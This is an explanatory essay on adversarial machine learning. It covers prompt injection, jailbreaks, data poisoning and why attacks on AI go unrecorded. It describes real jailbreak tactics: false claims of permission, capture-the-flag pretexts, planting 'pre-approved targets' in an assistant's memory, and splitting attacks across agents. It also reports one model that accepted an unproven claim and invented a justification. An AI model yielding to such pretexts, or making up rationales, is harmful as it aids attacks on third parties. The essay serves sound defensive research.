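# What defenders of AI systems know about attackers' methods, and how it shapes robustness research

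## Attackers, defenders and what each side knows

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The field is about twenty years old. Its early problems were narrow, such as spam worded to get past a filter. It now also covers chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that read documents, use software tools and act on a person's behalf. Researchers in the field aim for robustness, which means that a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail.

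Building a defense requires deciding which attacks to prepare for, and many defenders lack the knowledge to decide well. The knowledge gap is the difference between the methods attackers use or could use and the methods defenders know of and test.

### Who attacks and who defends

Spammers have been attacking AI systems the longest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case from Facebook. A spammer wants to post a pornographic image that lures people to a link, knows that software screens the posts, and alters the content or the account's behaviour to get past it. More recently, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and AI assistants.

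States are involved too, though mostly as users of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used Google's model Gemini in late 2025 to research targets, write phishing messages and debug code. Some invented a pretext to get help, such as posing as a security researcher trying out a tool. GTIG saw no direct attack on a frontier model by these actors during 2025. It often saw companies and researchers trying to copy Gemini by sending it prompts in bulk, more than 100,000 in one campaign. Some underground sellers also offer services that they claim run on their own unrestricted models, but that actually run on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers have bypassed.

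Other people attack models out of curiosity or for a prize. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points to social media and public contests, where skilled people keep finding inputs that defeat the newest models after automated attacks have failed.

The defenders are the developers who train the models, the companies that build products on them, and academic researchers. Developers and companies can monitor the traffic on their own services, but academics mostly can't see it. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

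### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a stop sign that a vision model takes for a speed limit sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an altered version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if the model gets x′ wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here D measures the difference between the two inputs, and ε is a small budget. For images, researchers often let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which a person would hardly notice. The change does not always have to be small, however. A malicious program can look very odd, provided it still does its damage and the detector passes it.

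Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds or changes some of the training data. Suppose someone adds photographs of stop signs with a small sticker on them to a training set, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained model may read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with the sticker. Security researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor.

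A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. Google has described an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that had already been broken into. Gemini declined, but it helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which students practise breaking into systems.

A prompt injection is text from an attacker that a language model obeys as an instruction. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides what a model reads into three parts: the application builder's instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, emails or the output of software tools. The model should follow the builder and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. Injection works because all three parts arrive as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions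 from data. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the user's message, as when a customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor.

An injection is indirect when the attacker plants it in material the model reads. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use the example of an assistant that reads documents for its user. One document contains both the information the user wants and a passage meant to redirect the assistant. The user is exposed despite asking for nothing improper. Damianakis and Psounis cite a working exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot that could extract data without the victim clicking on anything. According to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, attackers are moving from direct chat prompts to indirect injection and tampering with the components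 AI systems depend on.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse, and specialists define them slightly differently. Nasr and colleagues distinguish them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user defies the model's developer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to produce forbidden content, and an injection by its mechanism, which is text that overrides trusted instructions. The difference matters for the support bot, where the attacker is the user but the bot says nothing forbidden. By Damianakis and Psounis's definition, this attack is clearly an injection, and a single input can be both an injection and a jailbreak.

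### Threat models and tests

No defence holds against everything. An attacker who controlled a company's servers could alter the model itself. So a defender states a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without it either no experiment could show that the defence had failed or any experiment could. Researchers who attack a defence must also work within its threat model to show that it fails. If a defence is claimed to withstand one kind of small change to an image, finding a different kind of change that fools the model is useful, but it does not refute the claim.

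Damianakis and Psounis, for example, describe a prompt injection attacker who wants to override an application's rules. The attacker knows roughly what type of application it is but not the wording of its instructions. He can write either the user's message or one piece of outside material, by hand or by machine.

Threat models differ in how much access the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A "white-box" attacker has the whole model and can inspect its internal workings. A "black-box" attacker sees only the model's outputs, either with the probabilities behind them or as finished text alone. Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper in which the white-box attacker knows the training data and another in which it does not.

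With language models, the limits on the attacker and the definition of a successful attack have become less precise. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues contrast earlier work, which limited how much an attacker could change an image's pixels, with current practice, where the attacker may write any text and succeeds by getting a "harmful" answer. People disagree about which answers are harmful.

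The usual score in a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. An attack that works one time in fifty has an ASR of 2% when one attempt is allowed, but about 64% when fifty are allowed, if the attempts are independent.

The results of a robustness evaluation also depend on where the attacks come from. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. An adaptive attack is designed or revised in response to the particular defence it faces. In red-teaming, people or programs are authorised to try to make a system fail so that its owners can find the weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in all three ways and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the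 original papers had reported rates near zero for most.

One exact definition of robustness is the largest error an attacker can cause on each input within the budget, averaged over inputs. Usually nobody can compute this, because it would mean searching every permitted alteration. Testers use the worst alteration they managed to find instead, so the resulting figure depends on both the model and the tester's skill at attacking.

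### The order of moves

A company has to release its defence before anyone can attack it. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, an economics term for a contest in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses in advance and how much on repairing damage quickly afterwards. The attacker then decides how hard to search. A sensible defender therefore chooses its spending by working out how the attacker would best respond, which requires some idea of what searching costs the attacker and what a successful attack is worth to them.

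The capture-the-flag episode is an example of an attacker moving second. The attacker learned from Gemini's refusal that the plain request would not work, then succeeded with the student pretext. Google watched the same attacker reuse that pretext over several weeks.

Defence research also faces a heavier burden of proof than attack research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who change tactics, without making the system less useful.

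Still, moving second helps an attacker only to the extent that they can observe the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as having four layers, which check for automation, illegitimate access, suspicious activity and finally forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that evolves against a behavioural detector, describes further advantages for the defender. The detector could learn from 884,000 recorded events of normal computer activity, while the attacker got a single bit of information from a ten-minute live trial of each malware variant. The defender can also set up decoys that feed the attacker false results, and every update to the detector makes some of what the attacker has learned obsolete.

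This may not apply well to chatbots. A chatbot's user sees the reply at once and can usually recognise a refusal, which is much better feedback than a spammer gets.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard rule in security engineering is to assume that the attacker knows how the system is designed. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works.

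A defender may keep a small secret as long as it is easy to replace if it leaks and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the output with what the model should have returned. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a somewhat lower minimum for a convincing threat model: the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

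Apruzzese and colleagues don't want Kerckhoffs's principle applied to all research. They think it is proper to study attackers with complete knowledge of a system, but they also defend work on attackers with limited knowledge, who are a likely threat in practice. Some researchers would dismiss that work as a violation of the principle.

Both positions concern what the attacker knows about the defence, and a defender can adopt either without learning anything about the attacker. A company can publish its entire design and assume that every attacker has read it, yet have no idea what any of them will try. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to show that their defence withstands every attack that might work, which requires someone to think of those attacks first.

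### Possible attacks and attacks in use

A defender may not know which attacks are possible or which ones people are using. These are different gaps in knowledge, but discussions of AI security often conflate them.

Defenders who don't know what attacks are possible don't know their system's worst case. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, allows about 10^250 different texts of just 50 tokens. Random sampling is unlikely to find the dangerous ones. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. But attackers search deliberately, and they may easily produce a failure that is this rare in random testing.

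Defenders who don't know which attacks are in use have trouble setting priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to estimate how likely an attack is from what it would cost the attacker and what it would bring in, then weigh the damage, and only then ask whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his firm should prioritize adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detection. The question was fair, since their evidence suggests that real attackers mostly use simple methods.

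A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack can work but not that anyone uses it, and a log of past incidents can't rule out a different kind of attack next month. The field's advice has tended to favour laboratory work. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, gives "Know your adversary" as its first golden rule. It means modelling the threats to a system while designing it, which a defender can do without ever examining a real attack.

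Practitioners' rankings and incident records can differ widely, as they do for prompt injection. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models. Practitioners had ranked it first, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes the gap to security teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if few attackers were trying or if victims never noticed.

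## Why many attacks on AI systems go unrecorded

An attack on an AI system normally gets into a public record only if it succeeds and someone notices. That person must also have evidence of what happened and be willing to report it in enough detail for others to learn from. Each of these conditions excludes far more attacks of some kinds than of others, so a count of public records can put attacks in the wrong order of importance.

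### From attempt to public record

Most failed attempts never enter the public record. When a chatbot refuses a request or a filter stops a message, no damage is done, and the only trace may be a line in the operator's logs. Google did publish its account of the attacker whose plain request Gemini refused, but companies have little reason to do this routinely. Defenders therefore lose useful evidence of how many people are trying an attack and what they want from it.

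Successful attacks can also go unnoticed, because a manipulated model usually keeps running and returns answers in the ordinary form. Ransomware, by contrast, is hard to miss because it locks the victim's files and demands payment. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, point out that a company tracking its model's accuracy might catch data poisoning that makes the model visibly worse, or an attacker who queries it repeatedly. The company would probably miss a single altered input that produces one wrong answer.

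When a company rents its model from a provider, the company may know that something went wrong but lack the logs to explain it, and the provider may have the logs without knowing that anyone was harmed. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that 10 of them bought machine learning as a service. Investigators at those organisations can collect different evidence from investigators whose model runs on their own machines. It was also unclear which of the model file, the queries, the training data and the hardware they should collect.

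Some victims know they were attacked but don't report it. In a survey by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, 53% of respondents said they had withheld reports of breaches because they feared a backlash, yet 85% supported mandatory disclosure. These positions are compatible, because a company that reports alone takes all the embarrassment, while a legal duty would make its competitors report too.

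Even a published record may contain too little to be useful. OWASP collected 7,714 records for its 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, 1,075 of them, about 14%, lacked enough detail to sort by type of risk. Other defenders who read that a chatbot leaked customer data, but not how, learn nothing about the method.

### A worked example

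These losses can distort a count of attacks. If we ignore thin records for now, the number of public records equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of successes that someone notices, and the share of noticed successes that someone reports.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 50% |
| Successes | 500 | 500 |
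| Share of successes noticed | 20% | 80% |
| Share of noticed successes reported | 10% | 50% |
| Public records | 10 | 200 |

Attacks A and B each succeed 500 times. But an analyst who sees only the records would think B is twenty times as common as A, when attackers try A ten times as often as B. A company that divided its security budget in proportion to the records would spend about 95% of it on B.

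To correct the count, the analyst would have to know how often victims notice the attack and how often they report it, then divide the count by both rates. For A, 20% of 10% is 2%, and 10 divided by 0.02 gives the true 500. But the records contain neither rate. If the analyst used B's rates for A, the estimate would be 25 successes, a twentieth of the real number.

Trends in the number of recorded attacks can also mislead. Suppose victims of attack A install better monitoring and start noticing 80% of successful attacks. The number of records rises from 10 to 40, although the attackers have changed nothing. To a reader of the database, attacks would appear to have quadrupled.

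### The OWASP ranking of 2026

The records used for OWASP's 2026 list conflict with expert opinion. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, OWASP drew records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to assign each record to a risk. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to affect the decision.

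The practitioners' vote still carries three-quarters of the weight, and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence are far apart. That seems sensible for a first attempt with imperfect data, but it means the final ranking mostly reflects what practitioners believe.

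The vote and the data agree on some risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by another security vendor, reports that both supported ranking the disclosure of sensitive information second. They also largely agreed on excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. That risk rose from sixth place to third.

Prompt injection ranks first because of the practitioners' vote rather than the incident data. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on, had the widest gap between the two. It was near the top in the incident data, but practitioners ranked it near the bottom. It finished seventh, up from ninth in the previous edition.

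These figures are not an exact count of attacks, however. A model can produce misinformation without an attacker. Victims of misinformation also see the false answer, whereas the victim of a planted instruction may never see the instruction. Vulnerability databases list flaws rather than attacks, and a researcher may have found a flaw before any attacker did, so one entry could correspond to no attacks or to thousands.

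Sorting the records by risk may further lower the count for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine describes injection as a route to other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive information. If an attacker plants an instruction in an email and an assistant obeys it by sending out private files, a record that mentions only the leaked files would probably be counted under disclosure instead of injection. It is hard to guess how often this happened among the 6,639 records.

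### Three explanations for a low count

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to strong defence, which its document calls a "defense effect", according to Invicti. The count could also be low because the attack is rare or because victims fail to notice it. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, each explanation produces ten records.

| | Strong defence | Rare attack | Poor detection |
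|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Successes | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of successes noticed | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Share of noticed successes reported | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Public records | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A defender should respond differently in each case. If strong defence explains the count, relaxing it would be disastrous, because the same attempts would succeed 50,000 times at a 50% success rate. If the attack is rare, even a perfect defence would prevent only 100 successes, and the money might do more good elsewhere. If detection is poor, the damage is already 100 times as large as in the other two cases, and the defender should first find it.

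OWASP's explanation has some support. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models, and mature security teams do spend money defending against it. But people connected with OWASP are pessimistic about stopping injection at the model. In June, two months before the list came out, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson has said that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. In the list, OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled.

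These positions can both be true if the defence works outside the model. An injected instruction may fool an assistant that has no permission to send files, in which case nothing worth reporting happens. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to a single record turns "a breach into a log entry". So OWASP could be right about companies that restrict their agents tightly, though this leaves open whether most companies do.

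The explanation is too easy to apply. OWASP took the gap between vote and data as evidence that practitioners had underestimated the risk of misinformation, but that the data understated the risk of prompt injection. Both readings may be correct, but treating the two gaps differently requires a justification other than the count. One check would be to compare companies with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should record many more injections, provided they can detect them.

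Prompt injection may be rare because attackers often have easier options. The evidence Apruzzese and colleagues collected suggests that real attackers mostly use simple methods, and a stolen password still works on a company that has installed an AI assistant. Barracuda found injection inside phishing emails, so attackers clearly use it to some extent, but a few observed cases can't show whether it is common.

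A company can test its own detection without waiting for an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers run the attacks they consider harmful against their own systems and check that each leaves evidence in the logs that an analyst can trace back to the attack. If a company plants 100 harmless test injections and its monitoring flags 3, it can estimate that it would notice roughly 3% of real ones. The estimate holds only for injections similar to those it planted.

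### What practitioners know about attacks on their systems

Poor detection is a much more plausible reason for a low count of attacks if few companies watch their models closely. In an early interview study, Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they did not have the right tools. One interviewee said that traditional software attacks were a "known unknown", but that "attacks on our ML models are unknown unknown".

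Many of the security analysts wrongly assumed that the popular free toolkits for building models were secure against manipulation, because large companies had published them and must have tested them. Other respondents expected the provider of a rented model to have dealt with the problem. Anyone who believes either of these things has little reason to look for attacks.

Publicity may also have shaped the organisations' fears more than research did. When asked which single attack would hurt them most, ten chose data poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, which researchers had studied intensively. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reason may be Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users taught it to post offensive messages within a day of its launch. A financial company in the interviews mentioned Tay when explaining its worries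 about the advice its own system gave to customers.

In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) put that literature at more than 2,300 papers in six years. He contrasted this with a recent survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson also worked at Microsoft and was probably citing these same interviews, so his percentage should not count as independent confirmation.

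A later survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), reported cases of both poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial examples). Respondents who already knew about such attacks were more concerned about them. They may have recognized a real danger, or people may simply worry about things they have studied.

Mink and colleagues then asked why so few companies had defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through the freelancing website Upwork with an advertisement that didn't mention security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and some who thought they had were confusing it with an unrelated technique with a similar name. Only one had ever put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

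These people tested their models, often thoroughly, but they were looking for accidental failures. One team leader invited colleagues to feed a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Tests like these catch ordinary bugs and might find a crude attack by luck, but they are unlikely to find a weakness that an attacker has to search for deliberately.

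Some interviewees were wrong about what an attacker needs. An attacker can construct adversarial examples from outside a firm by sending inputs to its models and studying the answers. One interviewee, whose firm let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that only someone who had broken deep into the firm's computers could construct them, so he was not very worried. He would be unlikely to look for an attack he believed impossible.

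Responsibility for security was also unclear. Data scientists often did not know how another team had gathered the data they used, and one described his company's security staff as living in a different world from his own team. Several assumed that the security department would deal with an attack on the model. If that department knows nothing about models and the data scientists are equally unfamiliar with attacks, a strange output is likely to be recorded as an ordinary error.

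One participant, who worked on military data, had a very different experience and said of attacks on models that "we see it all the time". His projects may attract more attackers than sales forecasting does. His team may also have been better at recognising attacks, because it included people with expertise in both security and machine learning, which no other participant reported. The interviews can't separate these two explanations, and the same problem makes OWASP's count hard to interpret.

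Both sets of interviews predate most of today's AI agents, and most of the systems discussed in Mink and colleagues' interviews made predictions or sorted data. Their 21 participants were freelancers, mostly young men, and the study was designed to identify obstacles rather than measure how common they are. By contrast, the 28 organisations in the 2020 study were mostly (22 of them) in fields where security matters more than usual, such as finance and health care, yet even they were poorly prepared.

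More recent surveys suggest progress from a low base. In *Chapter 1* of a survey report by the security company Darktrace, 42% of respondents said their organisation monitored its models or checked them for drift, a gradual change in behaviour. Only 34% said it filtered prompts or otherwise controlled model inputs and outputs, while 60% said it restricted who could use AI tools. The question covered the risks of generative AI in general, including employees' use of public chatbots, so the share of organisations that watch for attacks on their own applications may be even lower.

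HiddenLayer found that 31% of the organisations it surveyed did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous twelve months. Among known breaches, the most commonly cited source was malware hidden in public repositories of models and code, at 35%. Malware may rank first partly because companies have decades of experience finding it and very little finding manipulated prompts. HiddenLayer and Darktrace both sell products that address these problems, so they benefit from alarming figures, but respondents would not admit ignorance to make themselves look good.

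Professionals' backgrounds seem to affect how much they worry about attacks on machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with experience of security work were more concerned (p = 0.035). Experience of machine-learning work made no significant difference, but it only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056), so the two results are close. The sample is also tiny, and some participants came from a cybersecurity conference. The finding is consistent with the earlier interviews but adds little evidence to them.

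Strong defence is unlikely to be the whole explanation for OWASP's low count, because the surveys show that a large share of organisations neither filter prompts nor monitor their models. Those organisations would produce few records even if attackers regularly succeeded against them. The explanation may well hold for the mature teams that OWASP has in mind.

### Researchers observing themselves

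Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* argued in 2026 that researchers have mostly not made up for what companies fail to see. Researchers look for weaknesses and write prompt injections in controlled environments, often against systems they built themselves, which the paper describes as "mainly observing ourselves". Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they lack information about attackers. The complaint is still fair, and it is consistent with the shortage of experiments on real systems that Apruzzese and colleagues found.

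Zenity Labs acknowledges that laboratory work has shown that AI systems can be exploited. It also names exceptions to its complaint, including reports by Microsoft and by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. It wants to know which systems attackers approach first, which tools they prefer and how their attacks are distributed, and laboratory experiments cannot answer these questions.

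Zenity set up honeypots, decoy computers that exist only to be attacked, with several cloud providers and in several regions. The decoys imitated AI services that companies run, including agents, servers that host models, and gateways that pass requests to them. Spreading the decoys out helps distinguish attackers who scan the whole internet from those with a particular target. A decoy must allow enough activity to look real, or attackers leave, but if it allows too much, they could use it to attack other people.

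Attacks began almost immediately. Some intruders tried to take over exposed models and run their own work at the owner's expense. Others connected automated hacking programs to hijacked models, in one case to attack a live website. Attackers also exploited newly published software flaws, sometimes within a day.

Honeypots avoid two of the losses in the worked example. A honeypot is a decoy with no ordinary users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious, and its owner wants to publish what it records. Vendors still choose what to publish, however, and Zenity's first account is a preview without full counts.

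The attacks in that preview are mostly on the software and servers around a model, and hardly any resemble the prompt injections that practitioners fear most. This does not show that injection is rare, because these decoys sit on the open internet and mainly attract people who scan it for exposed machines. Someone who hides an instruction in an email needs a victim whose assistant reads it, so a decoy without an inbox or a user would record none of these attacks, however common they were.

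## What the records show about attackers' methods

A few investigators have studied real attackers in more detail than a count of public incidents allows, using a phishing detector's logs, chat histories that attackers left exposed online, archived web pages and traces left by break-ins. Nearly all of these investigators report simple methods, but each source leaves out some attackers, usually the more careful ones.

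### Spam and phishing before chatbots

In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". Because they found so few public records, they turned to industry for three case studies.

One example is Facebook's four-layer spam defence. Many laboratory attacks need thousands of queries, and the first layer, which detects automation, tends to stop them before any classifier checks a post's content. The layers also share information. If an account looks fake, but not certainly enough to ban, Facebook may lower the limit on how fast it can post. Laboratory methods would therefore be awkward to use against Facebook. However, this case comes from the defender's side and includes no figures on how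 many spammers get through.

For the second case, a security company opened the logs of its commercial phishing detector. The detector checks a screenshot of a web page for signs such as a copied logo or a login form, and sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages out of hundreds of thousands. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasion. Most of the others were hard to classify for innocent reasons, such as a logo the detector had not encountered before.

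The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. On 25 pages the phishers had restyled the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, on 20 they had cropped the logo or other parts of the page, and on 16 they had left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. In laboratory attacks, by contrast, researchers usually calculate the alteration from the model's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the output. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that the phishers had done this, though they admit that nobody could be certain without asking the attackers.

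The study is also limited because the researchers saw only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled it completely would have been passed as legitimate and never reached an analyst. So the study is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence about the best phishers' methods.

The third case is a 2021 contest in which contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same to visitors. After each query, a detector returned its estimated probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

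Researchers often measure an attack by the number of queries it takes, which leaves out the attackers' own work. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two people who finished on the last day, while the third-place team was one person who finished in twelve days. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what their rivals did, so their finishing date overstates their effort. Even so, their method required expert knowledge of how web pages are built. The fourth team apparently automated its attempts and probably did much less work by hand. A real phisher might well prefer the fourth team's method, unless the target had a defense like Facebook's first layer to block so many queries.

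### Claims of permission

More recent evidence comes from the logs of people attacking or misusing language models. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini log the user's prompts on the user's own machine. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, described a collection of these logs from people it considered malicious or suspect. Unlike most attack records, the logs include requests that the model refused and what the attacker tried next.

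Talos found that most people just said they were allowed to do what they were doing. Many claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and the model often accepted this without proof. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, the pretext Google had already seen used on Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, in which an attacker disguises a forbidden request to get it past the model's safety training.

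One operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named as the sender, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were all former members. The model then wrote that "the ethical question evaporates" and made up a reason why the address lists carried the names of other companies. Talos found that the service had a history, going back to 2009, of harvesting users' address books.

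Some attackers planned further ahead. A fraudster wrote into an assistant's permanent memory that every target had been approved in advance, to avoid having to argue this in each new session. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and described the tasks in neutral words, so no single agent's task looked like an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* highlights this kind of task-splitting in its headline, although Talos's own summary gives more weight to attackers simply claiming they had permission.

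Talos concluded that safeguards did little when they engaged, though its own cases suggest they did somewhat more than that. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. Another told a would-be bug hunter that it would check for weaknesses but would not change any data on a company's systems. But the safeguards were inconsistent. In other sessions, the first of these users got active attacks going with just a few words, such as "my own server". Some refusals also came too late. Someone with almost no programming knowledge got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model objected only once it became obvious that the "test machines" were nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

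A claim of permission is hard for a model to reject because honest users make the same claim. A filter that can learn to recognise an odd encoding still can't tell from the words alone whether "I own this server" is true. One user in the logs, whom Talos judged to be legitimate, had listed the systems a real bug bounty programme allowed them to test and had catalogued more than 40 findings with the model's help. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that the models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

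Talos could not always tell whether someone was working for a client or only pretending to, so some of the "attackers" may be honest. It reports cases rather than counts, so its "most" can't be turned into a percentage. In one case, a cryptocurrency-mining operation, the recovered conversations do not show that AI helped build the mining tools.

### Instructions planted on web pages

The Talos logs contain direct requests from a user to a model, so they would not normally show indirect prompt injection. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot.

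The search began with software that picked out pages containing well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then assessed the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it belonged on the page, and finally people checked the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection that included examples of it.

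Many of the instructions that remained were pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an AI reader's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Some tried to keep AI away from their pages, in one case by luring it to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of the instructions were attempts to steal data, and Google's example was a site owner's experiment. A few pages contained instructions for the assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

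Google did not find significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Attackers could have copied these methods, but apparently few had, at least on ordinary web pages.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This increase is hard to interpret because Google gave no counts, so it could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, so if Google compared raw numbers, a larger snapshot in February could account for part of the increase.

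The method probably also makes attackers look cruder than they are. Google searched for popular phrases and acknowledges that it might miss uncommon ones, and a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid wording that every filter is built to catch. The archive also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and all private email, where Barracuda found its injections. A scan of web pages also can't show whether any assistant obeyed the injections.

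### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Reports on "AI threats" often mix two activities. Some attackers use AI to attack ordinary targets, such as a company's network, while others attack an AI system itself. A jailbreak can be part of both, as in the Talos logs, where people got past a model's safeguards to use the model against someone else. But a rise in attacks that use AI does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks on AI systems.

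The biggest change in the 2026 reports from Google Threat Intelligence Group is in how attackers use AI. The September report described a criminal group that gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords and access keys in under six hours. In November Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks, in which several AI agents share the work.

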